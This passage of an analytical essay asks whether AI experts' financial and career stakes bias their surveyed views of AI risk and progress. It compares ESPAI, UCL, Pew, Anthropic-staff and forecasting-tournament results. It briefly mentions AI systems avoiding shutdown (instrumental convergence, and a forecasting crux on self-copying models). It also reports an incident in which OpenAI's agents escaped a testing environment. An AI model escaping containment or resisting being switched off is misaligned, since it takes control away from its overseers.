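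People who have barely thought about a risk are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they fear it, so the median doesn't come from a group of deeply worried researchers. A milder bias is still possible. The invitation described a survey about the future of AI progress, which would appeal more to researchers who think AI will be important than to those who see it as ordinary engineering. Both groups may have thought very little about extinction, but the first could easily give it a higher probability when asked.

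Respondents who have thought less about the question are less likely to have replied out of worry, but their answers are also weaker evidence about AI. A researcher who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines knows how present machines work, but is otherwise in much the same position as Wiblin's chef. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Their answers are better evidence, but they are also the people most likely to have replied because they cared.

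### People who refused

The direct way to find out what non-respondents think is to ask them again. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this in their 2012–2013 survey, which asked several groups of experts when machines would reach human level and how good or bad the results would be. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31%) replied. They then picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help measure the bias. Three did. Three answers reveal almost nothing about non-respondents as a group, and the people who gave them may differ from those who never replied.

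Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had been attacking the claims of AI research since the 1960s, refused to answer. He told the surveyors that the questionnaire was biased and that all talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His refusal is a clear case of non-response bias, because he stayed out over the same opinion the survey was meant to measure. He would presumably have rated the danger from superintelligence very low if he had replied.

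Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in ESPAI in 2023 for a similar reason. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who fear an AI catastrophe. In some, respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

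Dietterich is right that the probability of disaster if such machines are built is different from the overall probability of disaster. Someone who gives 10% on that assumption, but sees only a 50% chance that the machines will ever be built, is implying a 5% chance of disaster from them. But respondents gave similar answers to the three direct questions about extinction, which don't depend on the assumption. His objection is therefore stronger as an explanation of why sceptics don't respond than as a criticism of the main result.

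Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who commented on the break-in there), didn't take part either, but her reason had little to do with AI risk. She generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract people with less email and a stronger wish to be heard, who tend to be more junior. If most of the 85% who didn't reply are like her, they are mainly busy, and the bias depends on whether busy people think differently about AI, but the bias is much worse if most are like Dietterich.

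In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they weren't taking the survey, and twelve people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. A small informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions. Grace doubts that the share is that high, and says that even if it were, the effect on the results would be small.

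She is right, but only narrowly. Of the 20,000 people invited, about 17,000 did not respond, so 10% of the non-respondents would be 1,700 people. If all 1,700 would have put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share of everyone invited who would give 5% or more falls from 55% to slightly over 50%. The median would then stay at 5%. If 15% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, the median would drop below 5%.

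About 15% of people who look at the survey's questions leave without answering any, which in 2023 would have been about 490 people. They can see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third. So most of them probably left because they were bored or busy, but nobody knows how many reacted as Dietterich did.

The same doubt applies to Delphi studies, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. One such study in 2026 drew on 272 experts. People who think the subject is silly are unlikely to join such a panel, let alone stay for every round, and the study can only combine the views of those who take part.

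### The pollster's own stake

The people who run a survey can also have a stake in its results. Scientific American reports complaints about AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that now treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. If AI Impacts' funders already believe that AI could end humanity, they would welcome a survey in which researchers agree with them.

AI Impacts replies that it has had no trouble funding this kind of work, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also points out that much of the money it raised for the survey went to respondents, to get more of them to reply. Grace writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

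This answers the charge of deliberate rigging fairly well, but not the charge of motivated reasoning, which the experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests can occur without any bargain with a funder. Grace's team has worked for years from the view that advanced AI may be dangerous, and in 2022 some versions of its invitation carried the logo of Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The choice of logo made no clear difference to the response rate. A sincere team with that background might still write questions that make catastrophe easy to imagine, which is roughly what Dietterich accused Grace's team of doing.

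However, several of the team's decisions have made this harder. It has kept almost the same questions since 2016, so it can't have adjusted them each year to get a more frightening answer. It asks about catastrophe in four ways and publishes all four results, including the awkward one that the narrower question got the higher number. It also asks about extremely good outcomes, and it reported that most respondents were optimists. Its website links to a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code.

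The choice of which results to repeat is less well protected from bias. People can easily round "between 38% and 51%" to "half" and shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". Grace warns against the second simplification, although her organization gains attention when newspapers make it. Journalists, campaigners and companies can make either one without having any role in the survey, and they are probably a greater concern for bias than the questionnaire.

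## Whether answers differ with what people have at stake

If stakes shape what AI experts believe, experts with different stakes should answer the same survey question differently. Someone at an AI company should answer differently from a professor, and an AI safety researcher differently from both. Researchers with valuable shares should differ from those without any, but the published comparisons are by employer and specialty, so employer has to serve as a proxy for financial stake.

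If people's stakes bias their views of how important AI is, company staff should expect the most from AI, because they probably gain the most from the belief that it is important, and the general public should expect the least. Stakes could bias views of AI's danger in either direction. Company researchers should sound more worried than professors if alarm is marketing, but calmer if AI companies play down risks as drug companies do. Safety researchers should be the most worried if their jobs bias them.

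If groups with different stakes in AI give different answers, the cause could be their stakes, but it could also be who joins each group, their colleagues or what they know. Stakes could also affect answers without producing a gap. For example, company salaries might make some researchers more alarmed while the most alarmed researchers refuse to work for companies, and the two effects could cancel out. But if stakes explain most of the alarm about AI, it would be surprising if no comparison showed a gap.

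### Company and university researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In the summer of 2024, a team from University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had put AI papers online since 2020. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited, which explains the lower figure that AI Impacts quotes. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the rest in industry or government.

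When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer named existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that the share was about the same in industry and academia. If companies taught their staff to emphasize extinction, industry researchers should have named existential risk more often than academics did.

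If 3.4% of the roughly 850 respondents outside universities named existential risk, that is only about 29 people, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of a percentage point. Also, most of the company researchers probably didn't work for frontier AI companies.

The survey did find some differences between employers. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we would expect from the comparison with drug companies. About 2% of university researchers named environmental harm as their main worry, and almost nobody in firms did. But 7% of researchers in firms named hype, compared with 4% in universities, even though hype brings their employers customers and investors. This may be because researchers in firms have to build what the sales department has promised.

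Some of these differences may be due to chance. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories and looked for differences by gender, employer and three other characteristics. That allows about 250 comparisons, and about a dozen could pass the usual statistical test by chance. But the differences on hype and the environment are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

The survey also asked whether AI companies, which have a direct financial stake in the answer, should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among researchers in industry, 43% said that companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of those in academic roles, and the difference was not significant.

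Tech Brew (2025) reported an apparent sign of self-interest in the same survey, since 25% of industry respondents favoured unrestricted training, compared with 20% of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without those answers, the shares are about 26% for industry respondents and 27% for the public, assuming that industry respondents answered "don't know" as often as the other researchers. So the industry researchers answered much like the public, even on a question about their employers' costs.

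Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found a clearer difference by employer. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States, drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

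The company experts trusted companies more than the university experts did, but the two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the company experts weren't simply more trusting people. Their stake in the industry could explain the difference, as could selection, since people who distrust companies have a reason to stay at a university. The company experts may also have seen how carefully their colleagues work. Whatever the cause, their greater trust in companies gives little support to the view that the industry creates unwarranted alarm about AI.

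### Naming a worry and giving a number

The UCL survey seems to contradict ESPAI, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A newspaper could use the two surveys to support opposite claims about how frightened AI researchers are, but much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions.

Asking people for their greatest worry can miss other risks they take seriously. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and will almost certainly fill the internet with lies. If she writes about the lies, the UCL survey counts her under misinformation, while ESPAI records her 5% estimate for extinction. She may still take extinction seriously, just as most homeowners insure against fire though few would call it their greatest worry about the house.

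The UCL question also didn't mention extinction, so only people who already had it in mind would bring it up. ESPAI names the outcome and asks for a number, which may lead respondents to form an opinion on the spot. O'Donovan's team similarly criticizes ESPAI, arguing that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

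The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%. The true share must be lower, because one answer could go into as many as three categories and some of these worries had nothing to do with catastrophe. But if someone feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, the team might well have put that answer under "malicious use", the largest category at 10.6%.

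The two results still seem at odds. A 10% chance of human extinction is far worse than any amount of hype, yet more people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk as their greatest worry. If the surveys reached similar researchers, at most about a third of those who give catastrophe a 10% chance would name anything resembling it. Perhaps many ESPAI respondents don't take their own numbers very seriously. Or perhaps people mostly worry about things they can picture and do something about, in which case the UCL question is a poor guide to what they think is likely.

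Either way, the UCL answers fit poorly with the theory that AI researchers exaggerate the danger to make their work look important. Researchers who did this would presumably mention the danger when asked what worried them.

The UCL team and AI Impacts both had views of their own, and each asked the kind of question that suits its outlook. The UCL team includes Jack Stilgoe, who made the "smokescreen" remark. Its paper recommends that policymakers work on harms the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones, and the abstract includes the 3% figure, which supports that advice. To its credit, the UCL team published the frequency of every category, so readers who disagree with its grouping can add up the numbers differently.

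Researchers' worry about existential risk or alignment depended more on what they expected of AI than on where they worked. The survey asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can, is inevitable, and 51% agreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A stake in AI's importance could therefore cause some alarm indirectly, by leading people to expect powerful AI, which they then find frightening, but it would also make them impatient to build it.

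### AI safety researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared AI safety researchers with other experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (10%) replied. Of the respondents, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average.

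| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

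The safety researchers were much more worried than the others, which could be because their jobs biased them or because worried people become safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also come through the same Cambridge fellowship, ERA:AI, with which Field was affiliated, so they may have picked up some of their views from each other. There seem to have been only seven of them, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths.

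The industry figures are consistent with 14 respondents, so the small gap between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated could easily be chance. Industry respondents were the less worried group, as in the UCL answers about public worry. But they were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, even though such work delays their employers' products. And they were no more confident than the academics that existing methods could produce AGI, a belief that would be good for business.

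Field thinks differences in knowledge explain much of the disagreement. He asked about concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is a basic part of the case for worrying about AI, but 63% of respondents had at most heard of it. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

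Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about AI safety. With so few respondents, a handful of safety researchers who know all the terms could also account for much of the pattern. Knowing the terms is also partly a sign of belonging to the group that invented them. Similarly, people who did best on a test of Catholic theology would probably be unusually devout.

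The Harvard audience that heard Soares speak is some evidence against Field's explanation, because before the talk, people there who already knew the arguments well were no more worried than newcomers. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could say they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, and Field's survey can't rule that out. Still, if many researchers have never looked closely at the arguments, their lack of worry is weak evidence about whether the arguments are good.

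### Experts and the public

Most people don't earn their living from AI, so comparing the public's answers with experts' should reveal a bias that the whole field shares. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults many of the questions from its expert survey.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
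| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, reports similar gaps on the economy (69% of experts were positive, compared with 21% of the public) and medical care (84% compared with 44%). But the two groups were about equally concerned about inaccurate information and biased decisions, and majorities of both worried more about regulation being too lax than about it going too far.

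British figures show the same thing. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet the two groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The exact gaps are unreliable because the surveys were a year apart and the researchers came from 92 countries, but the UCL survey found that British researchers answered much like the rest.

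O'Donovan's team also describes a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues on whether people see both risks and benefits in AI. About 41% of the 2,352 AI scientists saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. So experts can see large benefits in AI without thinking it is safe.

Stakes could easily explain the experts' enthusiasm. Three-quarters of them expected to gain from AI personally, which is close to saying they have a stake in it. But the public has a stake too. 64% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of the experts, and a cashier who expects to lose her job to a machine isn't neutral about automation. Some of the gap may therefore come from bias on the public's side. It could also arise because experts know more about what AI can do, and because people who dislike AI rarely choose to work on it.

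Pew's results for men and women suggest that money doesn't explain every large gap in experts' views. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. Both groups present papers at the same conferences and earn their living from AI. The men may hold better-paid jobs, but that can hardly explain all of the 27-point gap, which is wider than the 21-point gap between company and university experts in their distrust of companies.

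Americans in general were more than three times as likely as AI experts to be more concerned than excited. This counts against the barber argument, because if experts were worried mainly because worry benefits them, people outside the field should be calmer than they are. Americans haven't calmed down since. In five national polls from 2026, collected by Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

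Many of Pew's respondents were highly concerned about jobs or about losing touch with other people, and someone can want AI to slow down for either reason without thinking about extinction. Experts may exaggerate the risk of extinction in particular while worrying too little about everything else. But it would be strange for a stake in alarm to have that effect, since warning of mass unemployment is just as good a way to make AI look powerful.

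### People at frontier AI companies

Most of the researchers in these surveys don't work for the companies whose warnings started the argument. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed some who do for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they spoke to 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The interviews were mainly about AI that does AI research, and so helps to build better AI.

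Twenty of the 25 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Most of those who weren't very concerned were academics. In this comparison, people at frontier companies seem more worried than people at universities.

The interviewees suggested several reasons for the divide. Some at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier companies, which is a selection effect. One said that insiders know more because they had watched the technology improve for years and had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

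Academics also have a stake in what they say about AI risk. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics feared losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where failing to criticize looks like ignorance. So we can't assume that company researchers would answer like the professors if nobody paid them, because the professors' careers may be making them less worried than they should be.

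Anonymity makes deliberate exaggeration in the interviews less likely, since nobody's employer could get publicity from a nameless quotation. But ten of the interviewees came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers, and worried people may have been more willing to spend an hour on the subject. The four who had left frontier companies disagreed about how clear the path was, and they are too few to show whether leaving changed anyone's mind. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many more insiders share the concern, but not how many of their colleagues don't.

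A much larger comparison, Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults took part in August 2026. On average, the employees expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 75% of their working hours by 2030, while American workers expected 28%.

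The two groups differed mainly about the future. According to PyTorchKR, they had similar opinions of what AI can do now. If Anthropic's staff were simply boasting about their product, we might expect them to boast about the version already on sale. But a stake could still affect their forecasts, because AI's abilities in 2030 are much harder to check than its present ones, and because forecasts matter more to the company's share price.

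Anthropic's staff may know more than the public about where AI is heading. They work with people who build the next models, and they have seen several generations of models improve. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of other Americans said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Time savings that large could lead anyone to expect rapid change. But many of Anthropic's staff may write software, which AI does unusually well, and may be generalizing from their own jobs to everyone else's. Comparing them with programmers at ordinary companies would help to separate these explanations. People who expected little from AI were also unlikely to apply to Anthropic.

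Anthropic was also polling its own staff. It published the study on 16 October, and Anthropic's *Announcements* shows that it began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November. A finding that nine in ten of its staff expect Nobel-level AI within about four years was useful publicity. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have left out unemployment. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs and differ mainly in how capable they expect it to become.

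The study therefore shows a very large gap in belief that AI is near and important between people with an enormous stake in that belief and people with little or none. The published findings don't include a comparable figure for existential risk, so the 91% doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff are more or less frightened than the public.

### Enthusiasm and alarm

These comparisons suggest that a stake in AI is associated more with believing in its importance and benefits than with fearing it. People who gain from AI expect more good from it than the public does, and those who work for companies trust companies more. Experts as a group are less worried than the public. Outside the frontier companies, there is no good evidence that working in industry makes researchers more afraid of AI than working at a university, and there are a few signs that it makes them less afraid.

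Critics can fairly point to two exceptions, the safety researchers and the frontier company interviewees. But the first group is about seven people and the second is exactly seven, and selection explains both results at least as well as money does. There is therefore better evidence for discounting AI experts' optimism because of their stake than for discounting their warnings. If a machine learning professor says that AI will transform medicine and might also kill everyone, the comparisons give us more reason to doubt the claim about medicine.

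None of this rules out a bias towards alarm that the whole field shares. Comparing company researchers with professors can't detect it, because both groups would have it. Comparing experts with the public could, but the public knows much less about AI and has its own reasons to fear it. A better comparison would be with people who have studied the question carefully and gain nothing from either answer, which is why superforecasters are interesting here.

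## Forecasters without a stake and the record of past predictions

A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics or economics over the next year or two. Superforecasters' reputations depend on being right, and few of them earn their living from AI. A group of them studied AI risk in 2022 and ended up much less worried than the specialists. If they had been equally worried, it would have been hard to blame the specialists' worry on their jobs.

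### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Tetlock's earlier tournaments had identified the first superforecasters. The XPT included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and others worked on nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general.

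Participants first made predictions alone. They then discussed them in teams, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Each team wrote up its reasoning, and participants could read another team's write-up before giving their final answers. The organizers rewarded accurate answers to questions that would be resolved soon, and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for guessing what the others would say.

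The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Unlike ESPAI, it did not count a permanent loss of control as extinction, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The table gives median estimates for 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote them up with the institute, and the others from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

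| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that risk | Superforecasters | Specialists' estimate divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered disease | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from an engineered disease | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

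The specialists' disease figures come from only seven people. The organizers also kept those questions out of the team discussions because they feared spreading dangerous ideas.

AI specialists thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Nuclear specialists exceeded the superforecasters on nuclear extinction by almost the same factor, though they don't get stock options for studying nuclear war, so a gap this large can arise without a financial stake. For catastrophe rather than extinction, the gap is wider for AI than for nuclear weapons, so AI specialists may still have some bias that nuclear specialists don't.

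### Do specialists rate their own subject highest?

If the barber argument is right, specialists in any field should rate its dangers higher than other informed people do. The nuclear results are the best test because the institute also published the other experts' forecasts of nuclear catastrophe. Nuclear specialists gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 an 8% chance, as did experts in other fields, many of whom worked on AI. People who study existential risk in general gave it 7.24%. For 2030, the nuclear specialists gave a slightly lower chance than the experts in other fields (1% against 1.4%).

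The nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, higher than the 0.19% from experts in other fields but lower than the 0.7% from people who study existential risk in general. A parallel sample of college graduates gave the highest estimates, 10% for nuclear catastrophe and 2% for nuclear extinction.

All the groups of experts, not just the nuclear specialists, were more worried about nuclear war than the superforecasters were. A stake in AI can't explain why the AI experts were as worried about it as the nuclear specialists.

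Disease specialists don't fit the pattern neatly either. Williams reports that they gave a natural disease a slightly lower chance of causing a catastrophe than the superforecasters did (0.85% against 1%). They expected more biological attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050 than the superforecasters did, but their median forecast for attacks killing over 100,000 was zero, while the superforecasters allowed for a small chance. Yet they thought an engineered disease was a hundred times as likely to cause extinction as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster, or may have had other routes in mind.

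The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. Something more general than a stake in one subject seems to explain why some participants were more worried than others.

One possible explanation is selection. The organizers recruited some of the experts through organizations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the announcement that quoted the full report. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

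A critic could still make a version of the barber argument. Someone employed by an organization that works on all existential risks has a stake in all of them and could overstate them all. The tournament can't rule this out. But that stake is in a small nonprofit's mission and has little to do with the money in AI.

One team of forecasters noted that most research on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war, seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. The team said it was hard to tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the models had led to the campaigning. The same difficulty arises with AI safety researchers.

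### How far to trust the superforecasters

A forecaster with no stake in AI can still be wrong about it. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve quickly and often have a history to extrapolate from. Human extinction has never happened, so a forecaster who starts from its past frequency will naturally begin with a probability near zero.

The superforecasters may also have known too little about AI. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype of the kind that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. With 59 questions to discuss,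 few got much attention. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

However, the superforecasters thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or an engineered disease. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. People with nothing obvious to gain from AI safety research therefore wanted more of it, even though they thought extinction from AI was very unlikely.

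Four months of debate changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think both sides may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

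This result supports the barber argument more than any other from the tournament, since bias should grow where nobody can check the answer. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. We would also expect someone whose colleagues are all worried to overestimate other people's worry, even without a financial stake.

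### A longer argument between the two sides

The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger, who helped run the project, thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end. Their views still hardly converged, and he sees no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

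The two sides also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could change somebody's mind. They estimated how likely each answer was and how much it would move them. On average, they expected the best crux to narrow their twenty-point gap by about one percentage point.

That crux was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. Their first forecast looks less plausible since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment, although escaping a test is easier than surviving and multiplying afterwards.

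Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned side is about when AI will become dangerous. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned side gave 88%. Both sides also estimated the chance that AI would cause one of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned side 40%.

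The sceptics were as stubborn as the specialists, so the specialists' stubbornness doesn't show that their careers influenced their forecasts. Something other than salary probably kept the sceptics at 0.12% after weeks of argument, and the same thing may have kept the specialists at 20%. Karger suspects a difference in worldview, such as how fragile people think society is and how well they expect governments to respond to danger.

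### Have insiders expected too much from AI?

People in AI benefit when others believe powerful AI is near, so if their stake biases them, their forecasts of progress should tend to come true late. Some famous forecasts by the field's pioneers fit this pattern. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both men depended on military research money, so they had a reason to want officials to think success was close.

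In 2016 Hinton, who was then working part-time for Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, AI reads many kinds of scan very well, so he was partly right about the technology. But radiologists do much more than read scans, and hospitals still need them, so medical schools were right to ignore him. Also in 2016, Elon Musk, who had a financial stake in selling Teslas, said that one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, a date it missed by years.

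These examples fit the theory well, but people remember a forecast like Simon's because it failed. Fewer people remember that Dreyfus, who ridiculed the pioneers' claims, lost to a chess program in 1967. To find out whether insiders are too optimistic on average, we need forecasts collected before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Some forecasts from the 2016 ESPAI survey can now be checked. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT and its successors could do it about three years earlier. Respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, by around 2024, and language models could do that by 2021. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and a program to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by about 2019. Both of those forecasts were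 too early. Because the errors ran in both directions, they don't look like a general tendency to exaggerate AI progress.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of being able to do each of two tasks without human help by 2028: build a payment processing website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model. Coding agents can already do both.

ESPAI's longer forecasts support the same conclusion. In 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, it was 2047. If researchers had spent years exaggerating how near such machines were, ChatGPT should not have surprised them so much. The surge of investment in AI in 2023 could also have made them more excitable, but ChatGPT's ability to write essays and code was real.

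But these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, their answer was 2116. Researchers trying to persuade everyone that AI was about to change the world would not have given that answer.

### The tournament's AI questions

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison because people with and without a stake answered the same questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

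| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

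Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the group without a stake was further off. Even if the specialists' stake raised their forecasts, those forecasts were still too low.

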